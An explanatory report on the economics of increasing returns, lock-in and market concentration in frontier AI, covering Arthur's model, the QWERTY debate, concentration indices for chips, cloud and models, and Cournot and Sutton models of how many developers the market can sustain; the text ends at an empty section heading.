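# Increasing Returns and the Entrenchment of Early Leaders in Frontier AI

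## How can an early lead in a market become permanent?

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence yet built, and frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near that level. Their market may have increasing returns, meaning that a lead in size or use makes the next gain easier to win. If returns increase strongly enough, a firm that gets ahead early can stay ahead even after a rival develops something better. Its lead is entrenched once rivals, customers or governments can no longer undo it without unacceptable sacrifices.

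Economists developed most of the relevant theory by studying older products such as typewriters and video recorders. The theory applies to AI, but it needs some adjustments because AI developers own what they sell and depend on a long chain of suppliers.

### How a lead feeds itself

The simplest source of increasing returns is cost. Economies of scale exist when average cost falls as output grows, usually because a producer spreads a large fixed cost over more sales. A newspaper pays its reporters the same amount whether it sells a thousand copies or a million. Economies of scope are savings from producing different products together. A bakery, for example, can make bread and cakes in the same ovens. If one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could, the market is a natural monopoly. Water supply is the usual example, since a second company would have to lay a second set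 of pipes under the same streets.

Other mechanisms work through customers. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct effects, as with telephones, from indirect effects through a neighbouring market, as when a popular computer attracts more software, which makes the computer more useful. A data feedback loop is similar, but users' data improves the quality of the product. A navigation app with many drivers has better traffic information, so it gives better routes and attracts more drivers. The loop can weaken as it grows, because the ten-thousandth driver on a road adds little to what the first hundred revealed.

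A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by moving to another provider, such as the time spent redirecting regular payments after changing banks. Sellers who expect switching costs to keep their customers tend to charge low prices at first and raise them later. A firm with many captive customers earns more by charging them high prices than by pursuing new ones, and Klemperer points out that this leaves room for an entrant that pursues only new customers. Switching costs can therefore help a leader keep its existing customers even as its market share shrinks.

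Tipping is the point after which a contested market moves toward one or a few firms. The market for video cassettes tipped when shops stocked mostly one format and buyers had less and less reason to consider the other. Expectations matter a great deal because people join the network they believe will win, which helps it win.

Whether a dominant firm can exploit its position depends on who could replace it. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defined a perfectly contestable market as one with absolutely free entry and costless exit. An outsider could enter whenever prices rose above cost, collect a profit and leave, and the threat of such entry would restrain even a monopolist. Airlines looked like a good example because, as *Competition Law in Tourism* explains, a carrier can lease an aircraft and return it or move it to another route. A water company cannot do the same with its mains.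 Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and stressed that real markets rarely if ever meet it. In the looser sense that matters for AI, a market is contestable if a capable newcomer can still enter and win, however few firms are in it now. The obstacle is sunk cost, the money a firm cannot recover when it leaves. A company that fails in AI can resell its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on electricity and staff time for a model nobody wants.

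### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The economist Alfred Marshall saw a century ago that if several firms' costs all fall as they grow, one of them will eventually take over the industry. He could not work out which one, beyond "whichever firm first gets a good start". The Stanford economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this problem in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier working paper by Arthur, sets out the model's steps in full.

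Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, when their old machines wear out, and each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Half have a built-in preference for A and half for B, and the two types arrive in random order. Each adoption of a technology makes it more useful to the next buyer, because its makers learn from experience and improve it.

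Take a buyer who leans toward B. Let a and b be the built-in values of the two technologies to this buyer, with b the larger. Let s be the benefit that each earlier adoption adds, and let m and n be the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. The buyer gets a + s·m from A and b + s·n from B, and so chooses A when

m − n > (b − a) / s.

Suppose B-leaning buyers have a built-in preference for B worth 10 units, and each earlier adoption of a product adds 1 unit to its value. As long as A's lead is 10 or less, a B-leaning buyer still chooses B. Once A leads by 11, that buyer does better with A. A-leaning buyers already prefer A, so everyone now chooses it, and each sale widens its lead. The same thing happens in B's favour if B gets far enough ahead.

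Between the two thresholds, each type follows its own taste, so each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Arthur shows that the lead is certain to reach one of the thresholds eventually. If the preferences on both sides are worth 10 units, each technology wins half the time, and it takes 121 buyers on average for one to win. If the A-leaning buyers' preference is twice as strong, B needs a lead of more than 20 to win them over, and A wins about two times in three. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes could calculate these odds but couldn't predict the winner, because that depends on who happens to arrive early.

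The winning technology also need not be the better one. In another of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. That buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer, even though B improves faster with use and would have served a large population better.

What a government can do also depends on timing. If A leads by 30, a buyer who leans towards B is still 20 units better off with A. A subsidy of 5 for B would therefore change nobody's choice, and the subsidy needed rises by 1 with every further sale. Arthur adds that it is hard to keep two such technologies in balance, for instance road and rail freight, because a small subsidy to the weaker one achieves nothing, while a large enough one can drive the other out of the market.

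An early lead does not lock in a market if a technology gets worse as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first. Buyers then start to choose whichever technology has fewer adopters, and the two technologies share the market. They can also share it when returns increase for a while and then level off, because further adoption no longer makes the leader more attractive. For AI, this qualification may matter more than the lock-in result itself, because much depends on whether the benefits of scale, use and data keep growing or level off.

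The model also assumes that buyers cannot wait and that they ignore what others will choose later. No one in the model owns A or B or sets a price for it, whereas AI companies own their products and set prices for them.

### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

The best-known historical case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine so that its metal typebars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon appeared that had no typebars and so didn't need the layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

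David's explanation starts with touch typing, which was introduced in the late 1880s and designed for the Remington keyboard. A typewriter was worth more if more typists knew its layout, and a layout was more worth learning if more offices owned machines that used it. David calls this technical interrelatedness. It produced economies of scale across the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools. Manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, but typists' investment in learning a layout was hard to reverse, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

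David explained why QWERTY lasted, but he also called it "the wrong system". He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's rival layout, which had reportedly shown that the gain in typing speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their 1996 article in *Reason* magazine, *Typing Errors*, examines the Navy report in detail. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, compared with 28% for eighteen typists who received further training on QWERTY. But for the QWERTY group alone, the Navy averaged the first four tests and the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Correcting only the starting speed would nearly double that group's measured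 gain. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself, according to Earle Strong, a later investigator.

Strong ran his own test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which was considering changing the US government's keyboards. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on the old one. When they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. The sample was small, and the test was about whether an employer should retrain existing staff, not which layout a beginner should learn, but it is still better evidence than the Navy's. Given this evidence, David's claim that a large, known gain was neglected does not hold up, though his account of how typists, schools and machines came to depend on one another does.

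Klemperer argues that, whoever is right about Dvorak, early users had more say over which keyboard became standard than the far larger number who came after them. In the nineteenth century there was clearly a chance that someone would later invent a better keyboard, but it is hard to see what could have persuaded early typists to wait for it, even if waiting had been best for society.

### Which lock-ins are mistakes?

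Path dependence means that early events shape later choices. The dispute over QWERTY led Liebowitz and Margolis to distinguish three degrees of it in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*.

- In first-degree path dependence an early choice lasts but does no harm. If two video formats are equally good, it makes no difference that one of them won by luck.
- In second-degree path dependence the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People regret it, and changing it is costly.
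- In third-degree path dependence a better option was known and feasible, then or later, and people still failed to take it.

Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. First-degree cases leave nothing to fix. In second-degree cases, people made the best decision they could with what they knew, and keeping the existing technology is also right if switching now would cost more than it would gain. Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because a known and feasible improvement is a business opportunity. They take Arthur's example with payoffs of 10 and 4 and suppose that each technology has its own owner, who expects 100 users. They calculate that the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract early users and the owner of B up to 2,090, so B, the better technology, should win the bidding.

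Farrell and Klemperer accept in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that competition for a market can be even fiercer than ordinary competition within it. Competition for the market requires an owner who recognises the better technology early and can finance years of losses. Klemperer judges that late developers more commonly struggle.

A later entrant can also succeed, as VHS did against Betamax in video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and faced almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. The rival VHS format went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. Its larger cassette held more tape and so recorded for longer. Even in a market with network effects, Betamax's early lead did little to protect it against a feature that buyers wanted, at least while most households had not yet bought any recorder.

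Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of getting everyone to switch together like any other cost. If coordination is too expensive, the improvement was never feasible, and the case moves from the third degree to the second. This is consistent, but it makes remediable errors rare almost by definition. It also takes the cost of switching as given, when earlier decisions about compatibility or contracts may have created much of it.

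### Loop gain

In real markets, several of these mechanisms usually operate at once. One way to describe their combined strength is loop gain, the share of a lead that one turn of a feedback loop reproduces. A turn might be one product generation, in which a better model brings in revenue that pays for its successor. The following numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the idea.

A lead grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With a gain of 0.5, a 10% lead shrinks to 5% after one turn and 2.5% after two. The leader still benefits from being ahead, but not enough to keep the lead. With a gain of 1.2, the same lead grows to 12% after one turn and 14.4% after two, and roughly doubles after four.

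Gains that act on the same lead add up. Suppose that revenue, user data and customer loyalty each have a gain of 0.4 per turn, so that any one of them alone would let a 10% lead shrink to 4% and then to 1.6%. Together they have a gain of 1.2, and the lead grows. Three separate studies could therefore each find, correctly, that one mechanism is too weak to lock in a market, even though the three combined are strong enough. If imitation by rivals takes away 0.3 of the lead per turn, the total gain drops to 0.9 and the lead shrinks. A modest change can therefore decide the outcome when the total is close to 1.

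In practice, diminishing returns lower the gain as a lead grows. If the gain falls to 1, the lead stops growing but does not disappear. Different leads can also have different gains. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original version, but OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue.

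### The layers of AI production

Whether gains add up depends partly on which firms own which parts of AI production. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides production into five layers, each of which supplies the ones above it. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* uses much the same division and lists the features of each layer that could favour firms already in the lead.

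| Layer | What it supplies | Examples | Features that favour a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that perform thousands of calculations at once | Nvidia's graphics processors | High fixed costs, long development times, costly switching |
| Cloud | Data centers and rented computing | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Heavy capital needs, economies of scale, costly switching |
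| Data | Text, images, audio and video for training | Public web pages, a company's own user records | Data feedback loops, exclusive partnerships |
| Models | Large trained systems that others adapt to many tasks | OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini | High sunk costs, economies of scale, AI that helps to improve AI |
| Applications | Products that people use directly | ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot | Network effects, lock-in, default placement |

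The chips, data centers and electricity at the bottom of the AI supply chain are together called compute. The largest companies are increasingly vertically integrated, meaning that they own several layers of the chain. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) used American companies' annual filings to count the layers in which each listed AI giant sold something. The average rose from about two in the early 2000s to between three and four in recent years. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop" in which control of computing helps a company build better models, whose users then generate data for the next ones.

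When the advantages of dominating five layers belong to one company instead of five, they can all strengthen the same lead, and feedback loops that are weak individually may be strong together. Combining layers in one company can also cut costs and speed up innovation, so the spread of integration is not by itself evidence of entrenchment.

### Why permanence matters for AI

Entrenchment matters more in AI than in keyboards, where an inferior layout might slow typists by a few percent, partly because much more may come to depend on AI. Korinek and Vipra argue that if developers reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can, a concentrated market would probably give the companies in control unprecedented social and political power.

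The other reason is that nobody yet knows which early choices will turn out badly. A training method or a way of deploying AI agents may look sensible now and prove dangerous once hospitals, banks and ministries have built their work around it. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify this as the second degree, a regrettable outcome but not an error given what people knew. Someone would still have to correct the dangerous choice, either a rival with a safer product or a government able to insist on changes, and the OECD warns that remedies become difficult to implement once concentration is entrenched. In Arthur's model, the payment needed to change buyers' choices can rise quickly. With the numbers used above, a government that discovers a fault in A has to pay a B-leaning buyer little more than 1 unit to choose B when A leads by 11, but more than 90 when A leads by 100.

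## Who holds the frontier AI market today?

In late 2026, one company sells most of the world's AI chips and three companies sell most of its cloud computing. The market for AI models has no obvious leader. OpenAI has by far the most paying consumers in the United States, but models from the Chinese company DeepSeek process the most text on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many companies' models.

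### Chips

Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models, in August 2026, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The figure is rounded and could be a share of either chips or revenue. Nvidia's prices and profit margin also suggest a strong position. Its high-end accelerators cost about $30,000 each, and its margin has reached 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as extending beyond training to inference, the running of finished models for users.

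Nvidia's rivals include AMD, whose data center business took in $6.7 billion in its latest reported quarter, and about 150 companies developing AI chips. Google and Amazon are major customers of Nvidia, but they also design their own chips, which they use and have started to sell. Market shares based on sales exclude the chips they keep.

The market is different in China, where US export restrictions keep out Nvidia's most advanced products. Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. These percentages are based on the number of chips shipped, about 2 million in total, so a cheap chip counts as much as an expensive one.

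### Cloud computing and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 61% of it, according to Synergy Research Group estimates in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The OECD put the top three's 2023 share at 74%, but it may have defined the market differently, so the two figures don't establish a decline.

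Adding up the leaders' shares is a crude way to measure concentration, because it ignores how they divide the total. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) instead. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Three firms with 20% each contribute 1,200 points, while one firm with 50% and two with 5% each contribute 2,550, although both groups hold 60% of their market. Schrepel and Auer (2026) point out in *Special Issue*, an introduction to a set of articles on measuring digital competition, that such an index can determine whether a merger gets closer scrutiny.

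Synergy's shares are detailed enough to calculate the index for cloud computing.

| Companies | Share of each | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Alibaba, Oracle | 4% | 32 |
| SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% | 12 |
| Twelve others, including OpenAI | about 1% | 12 |
| **Total** | | **1,358** |

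Small firms hold the remaining 10% of the market and add about 10 points at most, so the index is roughly 1,360. Because Synergy rounds the market shares it reports, the true value could be a few dozen points higher or lower. A market divided equally among seven or eight firms would score about the same. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

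In chips, Nvidia's 90% alone contributes 8,100 points, however its rivals divide the rest. Within China, Nvidia and Huawei together contribute 1,940.

The cloud result depends heavily on what Synergy counts. Its total includes all cloud infrastructure, even ordinary data storage, but excludes computing that Google or Microsoft provides to its own AI teams. An index for the large clusters of chips that train frontier models could be quite different.

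### Four ways to count AI models

Such an index is much harder to calculate for AI models. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (November 2026), Stefan Thomas, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, explains that companies deploy models in so many ways that it is difficult to find data that cover the whole market and use comparable units. Thomas considers four measures: turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic.

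Revenue shows what customers will pay for but misses free use. Token volume is the amount of text that models process, counted in words or parts of words called tokens. The two measures give very different results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models account for 20% of token volume but only 4% of revenue, according to figures from the software nonprofit Mozilla cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Closed models earn the other 96% of revenue from 80% of tokens, or about six times as much per token as open-weight models. Measuring market share by tokens rather than revenue therefore favors developers of cheaper models.

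Token counts also depend on where they are measured. Most public figures come from gateways, which are services like OpenRouter. On a gateway run by the web company Vercel, open-weight models processed about half of all tokens in the two months to late August 2026, and 62% on August 22. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating this one gateway as the whole market. Open-weight models' share of the market in 2026 was 62%, 20% or 4%, depending on the measure.

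OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* counts only the tokens that pass through OpenRouter's own gateway. In the week ending November 22, 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had the top two models, and six of the top nine were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six processed about 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total.

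Some press reports present these figures as worldwide use. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, gives a total of 172 trillion tokens for "AI models worldwide" in one week of October, but that total covers only traffic on OpenRouter. A DeepSeek model processed 41 trillion of those tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked eighth. The ranking leaves out usage that companies buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and developers who want to compare many models or find the cheapest have more reason to use a gateway such as OpenRouter.

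Even a complete count of tokens would not measure useful work. The OECD notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than simpler systems. A model that needs twice as many tokens for the same task would appear twice as popular.

Downloads give another ranking. The main source of download data is Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, describes a sharp decline in the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI in favor of Chinese companies and independent developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines downloads with other measures for about 1,500 leading open models and puts Chinese models ahead of American ones. But download counts leave out closed models such as Claude, which customers cannot download. They are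 also a poor measure of use, since one download might serve a student's experiment or a product with a million customers.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert maintains a public dashboard of open-model adoption data, but considers all existing measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably run many open models for their cloud customers, but Lambert has not seen either company publish a breakdown of that use (Lambert, 2026, *How big is the open model economy today?*).

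Web traffic counts visits to sites such as ChatGPT's. It includes people who pay nothing, whom revenue figures miss, but leaves out requests that one program sends to another. It can also miss people who use an assistant inside an office program, who may never visit the developer's website. Web traffic therefore works better as a measure for companies with popular consumer sites than for those that sell mainly to businesses, whose usage it understates.

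Competition lawyers normally define the market, then calculate shares, then judge how much power the leader has. Thomas argues that these steps merge into one when no comprehensive market share is available. Without reliable shares, lawyers have to look directly at how firms constrain one another, for example by asking customers what they would do if their provider raised its price. Thomas calls for more research of this kind, especially surveys.

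### Consumer assistants and business use

In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used card data on 174 million American consumers to study payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four companies, 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. About five in six paying consumers therefore paid OpenAI and about one in six paid Anthropic, with some paying both.

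OpenAI's share of these customers, five in six, is larger than the combined share of the three biggest cloud companies. Yet Egan and colleagues conclude that competition for them is strong, because the customers are sensitive to price and increasingly regard the services as substitutes. This evidence suggests that OpenAI has limited power to charge them more.

The study excludes free users and businesses. Consumer subscriptions provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so Anthropic's position in the consumer market is a poor guide to its size as a business.

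Good figures for business use are scarcer, and some come from sources with an interest in the result. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology companies, commissioned the consultancy RBB Economics to write *Generative AI* (2026), which covers the market through October 2026. RBB finds the evidence consistent with effective competition and prefers vigilance to broad, pre-emptive regulation. CCIA (2026) highlights that 78% of companies use two or more families of models and 59% use three or more. It also reports that startups earned about 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, and that the three biggest American model developers had a combined share of 29% on one large gateway in June 2026.

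These findings are useful evidence about models and applications, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one the association draws. A company that sends nearly all its work to one model and occasionally tries another still counts toward the 78%. Startups that sell applications may still depend on a frontier developer's model, and the gateway figure omits direct sales. The association's highlighted findings also don't cover market shares in chips or cloud computing, where a few suppliers have the strongest positions.

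### What market shares leave out

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues that market shares are a less reliable sign of power in digital markets than in traditional ones. People can use several services at once, often for free, and switch easily between them, so shares can shift abruptly. Comparing prices with costs is better in principle, but Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, finds it difficult in practice. Serving one more user may cost almost nothing, and there is no workable way to include the development costs of a product that keeps changing. Nvidia's 75% margin is somewhat easier to interpret because each chip is expensive to make, though the margin must also pay for designing the next one.

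In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki, an economist at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes replacing any single number with a dashboard of six indices: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Shares and profit margins are used to estimate market power, while entry, mobility and switching help show whether it will last. Suppose two markets each have a leader with an 80% share. In one, no newcomer has grown large in a decade and customers are tied to long contracts. In the other, new firms regularly reach the top and customers can leave within a month. Both leaders add 6,400 points to the HHI, but only the first looks entrenched.

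A firm can enter a market without becoming a lasting rival to its leaders, so it helps to consider entry and scaling together. In cloud computing, Anthropic and SpaceX both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. But John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told CRN that many of the newcomers would find profitability "a huge challenge" and that he expected consolidation.

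Aoki's weights differ between technologies and over time. This makes sense, since switching may matter most for a chatbot, while access to inputs may matter most for a company that trains models. It also means two authorities with the same data could reach different verdicts by choosing different weights.

The OECD likewise separates how concentrated a market is now from whether it will stay contestable. Its policy brief lists the main risks to competition in each layer:

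| Layer | Main risks to competition |
|---|---|
| Chips | Dependence on a few suppliers; barriers to new designers and manufacturers; preferential access for large or integrated companies |
| Cloud | Use of a strong cloud position to win related AI markets; product bundling; preferential pricing |
| Data | Exclusive access to high-quality data; growing advantages for companies with many users |
| Models | A market of few sellers; lasting leadership through cumulative learning; selective access to the best models |
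| Applications | Tipping; exclusive partnerships and default settings that shut out rivals; higher switching costs |

Every layer has risks, but the OECD regards chips and cloud computing as structurally concentrated and finds leadership in models highly contested. In April 2026, 47 developers offered 453 active language models. Eight of them had a model on the OECD's "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance available at a given price. Models typically stay there for only a few months. This frontier includes cheap models that are the best in their price range, so fewer than eight companies may be competing to build the most capable models.

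The OECD still describes the model market as highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow. Model developers need chips and cloud services, and some of their suppliers sell competing models. Even a developer with an excellent model could lose ground if such a supplier gave its own models priority.

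## Do rising costs leave room for only a few developers?

A company selling a competitive AI model must spend most of the money before it has any customers. Korinek and Vipra divide the costs into a large fixed cost of training a general model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each area of use, such as medicine, and a low cost of running it for each customer. The training cost creates economies of scale. It also creates economies of scope, because the same general model can correct essays, find errors in software and plan holidays.

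### What a frontier model costs

Cost estimates often cover only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Korinek and Vipra cite $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Developers spend far more on experiments, generating artificial training data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how spending was split between final training runs and other R&D computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market filings disclosed what they spent.

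| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The shares are rough because they depend on assumptions about chip rental prices and how fully the developers used their chips. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost, and excluding its whole family of video models lowers the company's share to about 12%. All these figures exclude salaries. Korinek and Vipra point out that newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the market leaders.

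The price of a final training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of competing, and one can fall while the other rises. The research group Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Followers may not need to spend as much, because they can learn from the leaders' results and skip some experiments.

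Figures for 2026 are larger, but they include the cost of serving customers as well as the cost of development. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute this year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

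### Running costs are no longer small

When Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, which was probably close to what it cost to produce. At that price, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, but an AI agent that generates 10 million tokens during a long task costs $100. Models that reason at length before answering also use more computation per answer, so the premise of low running costs is weaker than it was.

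Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of its $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). That spending seems to include research and training as well as the cost of running its models. For each dollar it spent on infrastructure, Anthropic took in about 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). We would expect such a quick improvement if much of the spending were fixed while sales grew, although higher prices or more efficient chips could also explain some of it. Chips are getting better at running AI. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing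 capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Higher running costs make scale less decisive. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training, and the leader sells 10 billion tasks while its rival sells 5 billion. If each task costs 10 cents to run, the leader's average cost is $1.10 and the rival's is $2.10, or 91% more. If each task costs $5 to run, the averages are $6 and $7, and the rival's cost is only 17% higher. The gap is still a dollar per task, but the rival could now close it by cutting its running costs by 20%, through cheaper computing or a more efficient model.

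### How many developers the market can carry

The Cournot model, a standard model in economics, shows how entry costs limit the number of firms. The firms sell identical products and have the same unit cost, which here is the cost of running an AI model. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total.

Let m be the most by which the price can exceed unit cost, and suppose that every unit sold lowers the price by 1. If a firm sells q units and its rivals together sell R, it earns

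q × (m − R − q).

It does best by selling q = (m − R)/2. When n firms all do this, each sells m/(n + 1) units. The price also settles at m/(n + 1) above unit cost, so each firm earns

(m/(n + 1))²

before it pays for entry. If entry costs F, firms keep entering as long as these earnings at least cover F. The number that fits is therefore

n = m/√F − 1, rounded down.

With m = 10, there is room for nine firms if the entry cost is 1, four if it is 4, and only one if it is 25.

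The number of firms also depends on m. If m doubles to 20 while the entry cost rises from 4 to 16, the market still holds four firms. In general, n stays the same if m² grows as fast as F. The profit available in the market is proportional to m² (a monopolist would earn m²/4), so whether the number of firms rises or falls depends on whether the investment a developer needs or the profits it can expect will grow faster. Korinek and Vipra leave that question open.

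So far, revenue has roughly kept up with rising costs. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on compute for frontier training had long been growing about threefold a year. According to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. These figures do not suggest that costs are outrunning demand, though they measure revenue rather than profit and cover only two successful companies.

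Expensive computing at run time makes a small developer's cost disadvantage less important, but it also raises unit cost and so reduces m. The market then has room for fewer firms, unless customers value the extra computation enough to pay for it.

Fiercer price competition also leaves room for fewer developers. If customers regard two models as interchangeable and each developer undercuts the other, the price falls to unit cost and neither recovers its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the model market was close to it in 2024. The low prices of 2024 could still be followed by a concentrated market, because investors will not fund losses forever. Anthropic, at least, has since moved away from this extreme. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8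 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

The Cournot calculation treats the cost of entry as given. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), asked what happens when firms choose that cost themselves. The cost of the smallest workable salt factory is an exogenous sunk cost, because the technology determines it. A soft drink company's advertising budget is an endogenous sunk cost, because the company decides how much to spend on making its product more attractive.

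In a larger market, an improvement brings in revenue from more customers, so firms have reason to spend more on it. In the earlier example, with m = 10 and F = 4, the market holds four firms. If demand grows until m is 20 and the entry cost stays at 4, the market can hold nine. But if one of the original four responds to the larger market by spending 16 on a better product that customers prefer, the others have to match that spending or lose their customers. The entry cost is then 16, and the market still holds only four firms.

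Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, large markets could support many firms. Where advertising mattered, the biggest companies kept substantial shares no matter how large the market became.

Much of the spending on frontier AI looks endogenous. MiniMax used about 3% of OpenAI's research compute to build models that people pay for, though it could learn from OpenAI and others. OpenAI spent $5 billion to have a better model than rivals who were also spending heavily, not because a technical minimum required it. A larger market gives all of them a reason to spend more.

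Sutton's mechanism depends on customers moving to the best product. His *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) describes the market for flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. Makers spend a lot on research, but customers need different types for different jobs, so a breakthrough in one type wins few buyers from the others and many firms survive. AI could develop the same way if hospitals, law firms and factories come to want different specialist models. Spending would also stop escalating if most customers decided that cheaper models were good enough. Much of the traffic on OpenRouter suggests that some already have.

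In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build them. Only one, "Big AI", supports the frontier developers' current valuations. In that scenario, models remain distinct and each generation needs more compute, data and capital than the last. Investors who accept today's valuations are therefore betting on a market that few companies can afford to enter.

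### Money as a feedback loop

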